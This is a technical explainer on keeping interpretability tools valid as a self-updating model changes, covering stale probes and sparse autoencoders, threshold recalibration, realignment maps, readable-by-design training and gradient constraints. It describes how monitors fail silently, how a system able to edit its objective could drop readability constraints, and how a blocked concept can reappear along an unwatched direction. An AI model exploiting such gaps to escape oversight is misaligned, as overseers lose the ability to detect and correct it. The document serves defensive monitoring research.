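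Most of these changes were larger than a night of fine-tuning, but a short update isn't necessarily safe. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves on three datasets for 25, 100 and 400 steps. On every dataset, the thresholds were furthest off after 25 steps. At that point, false alarms at the worst layer on one safety dataset were about 21 times the target. They did only one training run per dataset, so the pattern may not be general, but it is a good reason to run checks even after small updates.

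The repair is easy when the update has preserved the probe's ranking of requests. An overseer runs 1,000 stored harmless requests through the new version and sets the threshold to flag 1% of them. In nine tests, this brought false alarms back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target on average. But it doesn't always restore detection. In the 15.12% Mistral example, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful requests after the repair, down from 39.6% before the update.

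### Translating new states back into old ones

If the direction has turned, the overseer can fit a new probe or translate the new version's states so that the old probe can read them. The translation is an affine map, a matrix A and a vector c. The overseer runs the same texts through both versions and chooses A and c to minimise

Σ ‖h_old − (A h_new + c)‖²

The old probe then reads A h_new + c instead of h_new. In the two-number example, A would turn the states back by 90 degrees. The texts need no labels, because the map only has to predict the old state from the new one. But the overseer needs the old version of the model or a saved copy of its internal states.

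Dingeto fitted such maps on about 7,000 pairs of states, and they restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. Only three cases involved probes that had gone stale. The other six involved moving probes between models trained separately from different random starts, which is arguably a harder test. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost performance, and recovering nearly all of it also required stretching the states along 16 to 64 directions.

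Duan reports that realignment repaired all 111 stale probes in a separate set of tests. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but recovery was often nearly complete. The probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

A probe's old threshold doesn't reliably work after realignment. When Shire and Kim realigned their models' states and kept the old thresholds, the false alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one common kind of map, and in 13 of 27 with a rotation. An overseer who realigns a probe should therefore set its threshold again.

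It is also unclear which kind of map to use. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families. More flexible maps reproduced the target states more accurately than a rotation did, but probes moved with them worked less well, even when the maps were fitted on 20,000 sentences. The flexible maps shrink some directions more than others, which distorts the direction the probe uses. This seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that rotation recovers only half, but Dingeto used far smaller models and mostly compared versions of similar models. Developers can test both kinds of map on a small labelled set, since a close fit between the states doesn't show that the probe will work.

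Alpman and Altun recommend fitting a new probe if the labelled examples still exist. Realignment is for cases where the examples are gone, for instance because privacy rules required the pharmacy to delete its customers' questions.

They also moved probes through an intermediate model. The typical result was almost as good as a direct move, but the worst probe kept only 47% of its advantage over guessing. Because its model changes every night, the pharmacy should save the original version's states and fit each night's map directly to them, instead of multiplying together a year of nightly maps.

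Probes also transferred badly when they predicted the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would change its answer to agree with the user. On prompts where the user pushed for a wrong answer, nearly all of the loss for one type of probe came from the two models behaving differently, which made the old labels wrong for the new model. An update doesn't change whether a question is about a child, but it may change whether the model leaves out the warning, so the pharmacy would have to run the new version to get correct labels before fitting or testing a probe for that behaviour.

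### Five generations trained on their own output

An SAE can also become inaccurate as the model changes, and it has thousands of features to check. Gupte, Cai and colleagues tested this on models trained repeatedly on their own text in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026).

1. Start with an openly available model, either Pythia-160M (160 million weights) or Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and an SAE fitted to it.
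2. Have the model generate about 5 million tokens of text, and train it on that text alone. The result is the next generation. Repeat until there are five.
3. Build a control line from the same starting model, with the same amount of training, but use fresh text from a public collection of documents each time.
4. At every generation, test the original SAE unchanged, and then a copy that has had further training on the new model's internal states.

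The control matters because any continued training changes a model. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's, and Gemma's was 1.46 times, so training on their own output had made both models considerably worse.

On Pythia, the frozen SAE did worse on each generation than on the control. It reconstructed the internal states less accurately and with less sparsity, meaning it used more features. This held for three SAE designs and three dictionary sizes, and the largest dictionary degraded most. On Gemma, an SAE at layer 5 hardly degraded, one at layer 12 degraded moderately, and one at layer 19 degraded badly. Overseers may therefore get a longer-lasting tool if they can read the same information at an early layer, although later layers often contain the more abstract concepts they care about.

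Further training of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) removed most of the reconstruction gap for both models. The new states were still easy to describe with a few features, but the SAE had to learn new features to do it.

This is close to a worst case for self-training, because the models trained only on their own output. A SEAL self-edit restates a real passage, so each update brings in new information. Each line had only one training run, so the results don't show how much another run would differ. All the figures are gaps between the self-trained line and the control, so they exclude any staleness in the SAE that training on real text would also have caused.

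### Measuring what staleness costs

When a frozen SAE reconstructs the new states badly, either the SAE is out of date or the states have become harder to reconstruct. To tell which, Gupte and colleagues use a linear autoencoder, a simpler tool that keeps k directions of the internal state and discards the rest.

Let the states have an average of zero, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in every direction. Let P be the matrix that keeps the chosen directions. The average error is the variance in the directions that the tool discards:

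L(P, Σ) = E‖h − Ph‖² = tr[(I − P)Σ]

Here E means the average over inputs, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The error is smallest when the tool keeps the k directions with the most variance. After an update, the covariance is Σ_new and the best choice is P_new, but a frozen tool still uses P_old. The staleness penalty is the extra error:

S = L(P_old, Σ_new) − L(P_new, Σ_new) = tr[(P_new − P_old)Σ_new]

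It can't be negative, because no choice does better than P_new.

For example, each state might consist of two numbers, with a variance across states of 4 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction. The tool keeps one direction.

- When the tool is aligned, it keeps the direction with variance 4 and discards the other. The error is 1.0.
- An update then turns the states by 30 degrees. Along the direction that the tool still keeps, the variance is now 4 cos² 30° + 1 sin² 30° = 3 + 0.25 = 3.25.
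- The total variance is still 5, so the error is 5 − 3.25 = 1.75.
- A refitted tool would get back to 1.0, so the penalty is 0.75.

In two dimensions, the penalty is always the difference between the variances times the squared sine of the angle, here (4 − 1) × 0.25. With more dimensions there are several angles, and the penalty lies between two limits:

γ‖sin Θ‖² ≤ S ≤ (λ_max − λ_min)‖sin Θ‖²

The term ‖sin Θ‖² is the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the old and new sets of directions. The gap γ is the difference between the smallest variance that the best tool keeps and the largest it discards. The largest and smallest variances overall are λ_max and λ_min.

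A tool's error can rise even when the tool is not stale. If an update adds 1 to the variance in every direction, the variances go from 4 and 1 to 5 and 2, and the error doubles from 1 to 2. But the best direction stays the same, so the penalty is zero. An overseer should therefore compare the frozen tool with a refitted one, not just watch the error.

Reconstruction error can also rise only slightly when the states rotate a lot. With variances of 2.6 and 2.4 along two directions, rotating the states by 30 degrees adds only 0.05 to the error. Gupte and colleagues point out that a small gap between the variances also makes the best directions easier to rotate, so reconstruction error may be least informative where drift is most likely.

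### Good reconstruction with different features

Even a refitted tool with a perfect score can have features that no longer mean what their names say. Write the tool's kept directions as the columns of a matrix W, so that P = WWᵀ and the features are z = Wᵀh. Now mix the columns with any rotation Q, giving W′ = WQ. The reconstruction is unchanged, because

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

But the features are now z′ = Qᵀz. Suppose that z₁ is +1 for a child and −1 for an adult, and z₂ is +1 if the question mentions alcohol and −1 if it doesn't. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

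z′₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, z′₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The first feature, z′₁, is 0 both for a child's question without alcohol and for an adult's question with alcohol. If the pharmacy still treats that feature as "child", it can't tell these two customers apart. The information is still there, since z′₁ − z′₂ equals √2 z₁, but reading it now takes both features.

A real SAE is also trained to use few features at a time, which rules out many such rotations, so the argument shows only that this could happen. This apparently did happen on Pythia. Gupte and colleagues fitted probes for 35 simple classifications, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, using all the features or only the best one, two or five. After five generations, the probes using all the features did about as well as in the control. Those using one or a few did worse, and training the SAE further didn't fix this. Gemma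 showed no consistent loss of this kind. Two other tests, which delete features and measure the effect, also gave mixed results.

An overseer who refits an SAE should therefore check the meaning of every feature that matters, even when reconstruction is excellent.

### Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows that SAE features can change a great deal without any self-generated text. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its internal states before and after, first directly and then through a frozen SAE. Both comparisons used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The table shows the results after training on 2,000 examples of one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

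| Layer (of 26) | Similarity of internal states | Similarity of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The features at layer 22 were already down to 0.740 after 400 examples. As in the self-training study, the late layer changed most.

The internal states changed more than the first column suggests. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, so the part of the new state at right angles to the old one is about 28% of its length. Most SAE features are zero until they cross a threshold, so a small change in the state can switch many of them on or off. Because the SAE was frozen, some of the fall to 0.557 may come from changes in the model and some from a tool that no longer fits it. The fall therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning rewrote nearly half of the model's concepts, and only a refitted SAE could help separate the two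 causes.

Still, overseers can't use high similarity between internal states as evidence that their tools remain valid. Shire and Kim found the same problem with linear CKA, a more elaborate similarity measure. Linear CKA between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet false alarms from the frozen probe roughly tripled.

### What to check after each update

Before the first nightly update, the pharmacy should save the version of the model it has examined, 1,000 ordinary questions about adults, a few thousand questions with labels, and several thousand texts without labels. They need to be somewhere the model can't edit them. The new version then goes through these checks before the pharmacy relies on any probe or SAE reading:

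1. Run the 1,000 adult questions and count how many the probe flags as being about a child. With a 1% target there should be about 10. Chance can easily move a count like this by 3 or so, which makes 13 unremarkable and 30 a clear sign that the threshold is wrong. A count near zero also needs attention, because the probe may now be missing children.
2. Run the labelled questions, and record the frozen probe's AUC and the share of children it detects.
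3. Fit a fresh probe to some of the labelled questions and test both probes on the rest.
4. If the pharmacy uses an SAE, measure its reconstruction error and how many features it uses, and compare them with those of a copy given a little further training on the new version.
5. Test how well each feature that the pharmacy relies on predicts the labels by itself.

The first three checks need only one pass over a few thousand questions, so the pharmacy can run them every night. Training an SAE takes longer and could wait until the weekly review or until the frozen SAE's error rises.

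| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen probe ranks well but flags too many or too few ordinary questions | Scores have shifted | Set the threshold again |
| The frozen probe ranks badly and the fresh one ranks well | The direction has turned | Use the fresh probe, or realign if there are too few labels; then set the threshold |
| Both probes rank badly | The information is no longer readable in this way | Hold the update and examine the model |
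| The SAE's error is high and further training lowers it | The dictionary is out of date | Switch to the retrained copy and recheck the named features |
| Reconstruction is good, but a named feature predicts badly | The information has spread over several features, or the feature's meaning has changed | Relabel the feature, or use a probe on the whole state |

If both probes rank examples badly, realignment can't help. Dingeto found such a case in a small model trained to keep certain words easy to read from its internal states. After only 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the AUC of freshly fitted probes fell from at least 0.98 to about 0.84. A more complex probe might still have recovered the words, but the simple kind that overseers normally use could not reliably do so.

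The most worrying sign of silent failure is an unexplained fall in alarms, which looks like an improvement in the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when a frozen probe supplies the training signal, its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. The stored questions can also stop resembling what customers ask. A pharmacist who labels a few dozen recent questions each week, including ones the probe didn't flag, would catch some failures that the stored set can't reveal.

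Even the direct check, counting alarms on stored harmless requests, is imperfect. Across many layers and nine of the tests, it detected 94% of the cases in which Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A rule based on AUC detected only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

A company with hundreds of probes may not have time to retest them all at once. Duan trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available beforehand. When there was time to recheck only 30% of the probes, rechecking those the program ranked highest found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than simpler ways of choosing. Duan recommends using the program to decide what to test first, not as a replacement for testing.

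### From small models to large ones

The studies of drifting SAEs used models with at most 2 billion weights, and the tests of frozen probes went up to 9 billion. The algebra applies at any size, and probes went stale in several families of models, so an overseer of a much larger system should expect the same problems, though these results don't establish how fast they would develop. Gupte and colleagues found lasting damage to single features in Pythia but not consistently in Gemma. The two models also differed in learning rate and numerical precision, so the difference in damage may have little to do with size.

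Some evidence suggests that fitting new probes will work at least as well on larger models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted probes to successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model, during its first stage of training. With a million labels, the probes' error fell as training progressed, from 0.286 to 0.151 for the model with 7 billion weights and from 0.177 to 0.103 for the one with 32 billion. Errors were lower still on the released base models, at 0.111 and 0.072. Further training and greater size both made the information easier to read. But each version got a new probe, so the results don't show how long an old probe would stay accurate, and few overseers have a million labels.

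Using a finished monitor on another model is riskier. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor meant to detect when fine-tuning is making a model misbehave broadly. Calibrated on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the monitor worked well on Phi-4 but much less reliably on a Qwen model with 14 billion. In the blind tests, a simple linear version missed 34.5% of bad cases, and two more flexible versions missed 94.5% and 100%. The monitor also failed when it had been calibrated for a clean starting model but the run began from a misaligned one, and recalibrating did not make it comparably reliable on such runs. Overseers of a self-modifying system therefore need to start from a version they have examined by other means.

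None of these studies followed a large model through hundreds of small updates. The longest chain was five generations, which the pharmacy's model would pass in its first week. A developer with a larger model can reuse the checks, but has to measure that model to set the thresholds, choose the kind of map and decide how often to refit the SAEs.

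## Training a model so that its internal states can be read

Probes and sparse autoencoders need repair after many updates, and they can recover only what the model happens to keep in readable form. Developers could instead require readability during training. Dingeto compares the two approaches by first auditing a tool that explains a finished model and then training a model to keep chosen information readable.

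### Explanations that score well without being accurate

A natural-language autoencoder is meant to put an internal state into words. Developers train its two parts together while the model under study stays fixed.

1. The verbaliser receives an internal state h and writes a short text z about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original state.
3. Training rewards the pair when ĥ points in nearly the same direction as h.

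This needs no labels, and every explanation comes with a score:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and states from unrelated inputs, so 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

Suppose a parent asks the pharmacy about paracetamol for a four-year-old, and the explanation mentions ibuprofen. If both words lead the reconstructor to nearly the same state, the mistake costs almost nothing. To find such claims, Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured how far the score fell:

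Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with claim c changed)

A claim counts as grounded if the fall exceeds a threshold. Grounded doesn't mean true, only that the reconstruction depends on the claim.

Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The figure was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

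Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the test misses some grounded claims. In one control, a similar test recovered a topic known to be in the internal state only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 2.1 / 0.28 = 7.5%, which is still small. This estimate is rough because specific facts may be harder or easier to detect than topics.

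Other tests suggest that an explanation's score depends mostly on its general meaning. Paraphrasing the explanations preserved 89% of the score, while masking their content words left 4%. Probes on the same internal states were about a third as accurate for specific facts as for the general topic. Many of the details the autoencoder gets wrong therefore don't seem to be readable from those states at all, so the autoencoder isn't the only cause of the errors.

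A second problem appeared in small models that Dingeto trained on template stories, where the true content of every state was known. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the explanation put Mia at a market with a mirror. The explanation still scored 0.94, and changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score. The verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code in which false words carried useful information. Such codes appeared in all five standard runs. When the reconstructor was trained separately, the share of these false claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

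Dingeto tried two repairs. Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims changed its sentence structure but didn't make more of its claims grounded. Training the small models to make their internal states resemble the reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that probes had been able to read. The models' perplexity didn't change, so an ordinary performance test would not have detected the erasure.

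### RECAP: paying for readability during training

Dingeto's alternative, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the model together with simple linear predictors that read one of its layers:

L_total = L_LM + wL_pred

L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss, and L_pred is high when the predictors fail to recover the designated information. L_pred is the same kind of penalty as the one for the pharmacy's reserved age-group number, except that the information can lie along any direction the predictors can find. The correct answers come from the text, so the model can't satisfy the requirement by matching its own reconstruction.

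On the template stories, new probes could then decode all the designated content that had appeared so far, and newly trained verbalisers produced correct descriptions of it. The private codes disappeared. Language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms).

Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, an existing model with 160 million weights. The predictors had to identify which words from a list of common content words had appeared in the last 64 tokens, and which listed word, if any, was eight tokens back. The table shows the cost and how accurately fresh probes detected whether the words were present. "Balanced" means the loss gives extra weight to the rare cases where a word is present.

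| Words designated | Loss for the predictors | Cost (nats) | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced, w = 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Unbalanced, w = 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced, w = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced, w = 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

A 0.010-nat increase in loss raises perplexity by about 1%, since e^0.010 ≈ 1.01. The 95% interval runs from −0.015 to 0.034, so the true increase could be zero or three times as large. An increase of 0.20 nats raises perplexity by 22%. Some of that rise may come from the tenfold larger w rather than the longer list, because the two balanced runs differ in both.

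Balancing the loss matters because most words are absent from most passages. With 512 words and an unbalanced loss, the predictors scored well by always predicting "absent", and newly trained probes recovered no additional information. Developers who use this method should therefore evaluate it with newly trained probes rather than the predictors' training loss.

The benefit only partly carried over to the written explanations. Of the words a new verbaliser named, 44% were correct on the RECAP model, compared with 6% on an otherwise similar control. These figures aren't comparable with the 2% from the Qwen audit, which used a different model and measured grounding instead of truth. On the RECAP model, a probe set to find as many words as the verbaliser was correct about 80% of the time. The verbaliser's precision stayed between 44% and 63%, and neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct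 reward for truth closed the gap with the probe.

An overseer would do better to use the probe to check the explanation. Such a probe separated true from false claims with an AUC of 0.965 on the RECAP model and 0.823 on the control. When Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the AUC was still 0.952 on the RECAP model but fell to 0.508 on the control, no better than guessing. This is good evidence for training the model this way, although the tests covered a short list of words in one small model.

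The model might not use the information it keeps readable. When Dingeto replaced the internal state at the supervised layer, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Designs that change the computation itself

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a design intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. RECAP doesn't guarantee this, because its predictors read the internal state but aren't on that path. The main alternatives in the survey restrict the path itself.

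In a concept bottleneck, the model computes how strongly each of a list of named concepts applies, then computes its output from those values. The strict version discards any useful information that the listed concepts don't capture, which often lowers accuracy. Many versions therefore add an unnamed channel, but this lets information bypass the named concepts. One of them, CB-LLM, uses further training to remove concept-related information from the extra channel.

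Modular routing divides a layer into modules, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Overseers can record which experts handled a question. However, developers usually train routers to spread the work evenly, so an expert may not correspond to a recognisable subject. Some newer designs tie routing to tasks or languages. Others use hundreds of thousands of very small experts, but training can leave some of these almost unused.

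Sparse activations allow only a few units to be strongly active at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an early version called SoLU, which multiplies each unit's input by its share of a softmax:

SoLU(u) = u × softmax(u)

For two units with inputs 4 and 1, the softmax gives about 0.953 and 0.047. Multiplying each input by its softmax value gives outputs of 3.81 and 0.05, so the strong unit suppresses the weak one. With this constraint, more units came to represent a single recognisable concept. But the weak units still held mixtures of many features, which a later normalisation step could amplify again, so some of the network's information remained hard to read.

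Barez and colleagues suggest that this is a reason to constrain the whole network, which sparse weights do by removing most of its connections.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code in the usual way, except that they forced most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

1. Take an ordinary training step.
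2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights and set all the others to zero.
3. Repeat, gradually keeping fewer weights. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 remains.

To test whether this helped, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could still perform the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models with almost no zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit's units badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

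One circuit determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its units is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

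Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should dilute that average, so the researchers predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence for an explanation than a plausible description of the units.

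These are favourable examples. The team chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be difficult to trace for someone who did not already know the task. More complex tasks still involved units with several functions.

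Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser made it easier to read but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect this method to produce an interpretable frontier model.

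Later work has done more to explain weight-sparse models in detail than to scale them up. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used models with only five layers and internal states of 256 numbers, trained on simple children's stories. Barez and colleagues still list unstable training and poor scaling as the main limitations of this approach.

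An option that requires less compute is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one and learn maps, called bridges, between their internal states. In two tests, changing a readable unit in the sparse model produced the expected kind of change in the dense model, though the effect was weaker in the second test. If the dense model retrained itself every night, the bridges would probably become less accurate, as probes do.

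### A concept bottleneck with 8 billion weights

Concept bottlenecks have reached a much more useful size. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Before the model scores possible output tokens, it splits its final internal state into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, combines vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts, which a separate model used to label the training text. u does the same for about three times as many unnamed concepts, and the residual, ε, is whatever remains. The last step is linear, so an overseer can calculate exactly how much each concept added to a token's score.

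Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the bottleneck added a penalty that stayed roughly constant with scale. This is strong evidence that a large model can be built to be readable without ruining its performance.

It is weaker evidence that people can read most of what the model does. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original state, so the architecture by itself does not block any information. The developers encouraged the model to use the concepts by randomly dropping ε during training. Concepts carried about 88% of the prediction by the developers' measure, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. Removing ε would have raised it to 100%, but the developers kept ε because removing it reduced the model's capability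 too much.

A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. Its calculated effect on the output would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand the reason for it.

Late in pretraining, the named and unnamed parts began to hold overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a schedule that hid more of the text from the model while relying less on the correct concept labels. They had seen no sign of the problem in their small trials. Readability can evidently get worse even while developers are training for it.

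Changing a concept was also harder than reading it. Late in pretraining, strengthening a concept made it appear more strongly in the text, on average, than prompting for it did, but the writing became much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however much the team strengthened them. Training had not included such interventions, so the team added a phase of them afterwards. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary Qwen model, concluded that such methods couldn't correct the models' errors despite near-perfect internal representations.

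### What remains after an update

None of these experiments let a model modify itself. The closest evidence comes from Dingeto, who continued training the RECAP version of Pythia-160M, the small model mentioned earlier, without the predictors. Within 250 steps, the designated words became much harder for fresh probes to read. After 2,000 steps, the AUC was 0.79–0.81, close to the control's 0.77–0.79, and accuracy at naming the listed word eight tokens back had fallen from 99% to 17%. The decline was the same whether the new text came from the original source or a different one, so the missing predictors caused it, not a change of subject.

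Using the predictors on every tenth step slowed the loss of readability. After 2,000 steps, the AUC was 0.85–0.90 and accuracy on the earlier word was 89%. The advantage over the control fell to 88% of its original size for the earlier word and to 37–54% for the words' presence. Dingeto describes this as retaining most of the readability, which is true for the earlier word but not consistently for the words' presence. Each condition had only one training run.

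The first 250 steps covered about 16 million tokens, far more than a pharmacy's weekly leaflets contain. The pharmacy's model might therefore stay readable for many nights, though this depends on the learning rate and how often it repeats each text. A system that learns continuously from everything it reads would reach 16 million tokens much sooner.

For the other designs, what survives has to be inferred from how they work. In the table, only the RECAP row has experimental support.

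| Design | What an ordinary update leaves in place | What may lapse | How a system could remove the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Nothing that enforces readability | The designated information may become unreadable | Drop the predictors' loss |
| Sparse weights | The layers, but not necessarily the zeros | The small number of connections | Skip the step that sets weights to zero |
| Concept bottleneck | The concept layer and the exact split of each score | The match between concepts and their names, and how much goes through them | Omit the concept labels, or bypass the layer |
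| Modular routing | The experts and a record of which ones handled each token | What each expert does | Change the router or merge the experts |
| Sparse activations | The function that suppresses weak units | What the active units stand for | Replace the function |

Sparse weights look like a permanent property of the architecture, but they depend on the update rule. Take the matrix diag(2, 1), which has two zeros. A small LoRA update could add 0.1 to all four entries:

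[2, 0; 0, 1] + [0.1, 0.1; 0.1, 0.1] = [2.1, 0.1; 0.1, 1.1]

An update of this kind makes the zero weights nonzero. In a large matrix, a single update could create a connection between every pair of units. Developers could set the small weights back to zero, but this would also delete part of what the model had just learned. A safer update program would change only the weights that were already nonzero, which would limit what the model can learn.

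Concept bottlenecks and routing persist better because an ordinary update changes the model's weights without rearranging its layers. However, a value can stop matching its name while the structure stays in place. After a year of training without concept labels, a value named "child" might also respond to short questions or simple language. The model would still compute the value and the display would still call it "child", so this could mislead an overseer more than an obviously broken probe would.

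Whether the system can remove a constraint depends on its permissions. A system that controls its own objective or layers could drop any of these constraints by accident, just as it could weaken the pharmacy's age-group penalty. If it keeps whichever version performs best, it would also tend to select versions without a constraint that reduces performance. RECAP worsened performance by 0.14–0.20 nats for 512 words, so dropping it might look like an improvement. For 64 words, the effect was too small to measure reliably.

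As with that penalty, the developers need to keep the zeroing step and the layer definitions where the model can't edit them. They also need to protect the labels. Software can check the text against word lists, but someone or something has to decide whether a question concerns a child. If the model supplied those labels, it could learn to satisfy its own mistaken definition.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, propose that certifiers use standard tests to confirm that circuits behave consistently across model versions. They report no experiments, but Dingeto's results support repeating such tests. A program can quickly count nonzero weights or confirm that the concept layer still exists, but checking that "child" still means child takes labelled questions and fresh probes, the same work as for a model without the constraint. Limits on each update, which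 the next section covers, could slow the decline between checks.

### Information that nobody thought to designate

A serious objection to training for readability is that developers must know in advance what they want to read. The pharmacy can designate the patient's age, but a self-modifying model might develop a dangerous tendency that nobody has imagined. Dingeto's results support this objection, because for common words just outside the designated list, probes were no better at catching false claims on the RECAP model than on the control (AUC 0.66 against 0.70).

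A longer list of concepts helps only to a point. Steerling-8B has 33,000 concepts, far more than any team could label by hand, and the additional overhead was modest. In blind ratings of a small sample, people found the automatically written concept names at least as fitting as names written by other people. But a library built from existing documents contains ideas that people have already written about, so it may lack an unusual strategy that a model discovers during training.

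Other designs avoid a fixed list of concepts. Sparse weights make a model's connections easier to trace, whatever they represent, and unnamed concepts let the model represent information that researchers didn't anticipate. Someone must still work out what those units and concepts mean, so these designs still need post-hoc interpretability. Most of the evidence for sparse circuits comes from tasks that researchers chose in advance, so it doesn't show that an overseer would notice an unexpected behaviour.

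Gao, Meng and colleagues suggest using post-hoc tools to discover concepts for intrinsic designs, which seems the best reply to the objection. Suppose a comparison of two versions shows that words about alcohol have become more likely, and further tests show that the pharmacy's model now gives different advice to people who drink. The developers could add alcohol use to the designated information and train the model to keep it readable. In Dingeto's runs using the reliable setting with the least overhead, the predictors after 400 steps were still close to chance at identifying the earlier word, so the pharmacy would have to rely on ordinary probes until the new training took effect.

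## Constraining each update as it is made

Besides training a model to be readable, developers can limit what each update may change without altering the architecture. These methods act on the gradient or the training objective, so they don't affect edits that a model writes directly into its weights.

### Splitting a gradient into features

One text can teach a model several things at once. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of arithmetic worked out in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to estimate how strongly a text teaches each thing.

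During training, the program calculates a gradient, g, for the internal state at every token. It records how the loss would change if each number in the state rose slightly. If the SAE gives feature i the vector dᵢ and the strength aᵢ, the feature's contribution is

cᵢ = mean over tokens of aᵢ(dᵢ · g)

Suppose that at one token the arithmetic feature has strength 2 and dᵢ · g = −0.3, while the pirate feature has strength 3 and dᵢ · g = −0.4. The contributions are −0.6 and −1.2, so a 10% increase in strength would lower the loss by about 0.06 for the arithmetic feature and about 0.12 for the pirate feature. By this measure, training on the text pushes the model twice as hard towards pirate speech as towards arithmetic.

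Goodfire's breakdown also included features for words of encouragement and for sentences that start with "So", which have nothing to do with arithmetic. An overseer could use a list like this to notice side effects before an update happens, whereas model diffing finds them only afterwards.

The list can be incomplete because the formula multiplies by the feature's current strength. A feature that is inactive on the text therefore always scores zero, even if training is about to activate it. The names also depend on the accuracy of the SAE's labels, and the SAE can become outdated as training continues. Goodfire calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says that drift in what features mean is perhaps the hardest problem for its approach.

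### Why blocking a direction fails

The obvious next step is to delete the pirate direction, d, from the gradient and train on what remains:

g′ = g − (d · g)d

According to Goodfire, this eventually fails because the model finds another way to express the concept. The essay gives no experiment for this, but a small example shows how it could happen. Let the internal state be two numbers, x and y, and let the model's tendency to use pirate words be

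s = x + 0.2y

The SAE has labelled the x direction "pirate speech". To fit the training texts, s has to rise by 1. Ordinary training would mostly raise x. If the developers block x, the gradient still has a small component along y, so training can raise y by 5 instead, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. The model then talks like a pirate as much as it would have without the block. The feature labelled "pirate speech" hasn't changed, so an overseer who watches only that feature would conclude that the block worked.

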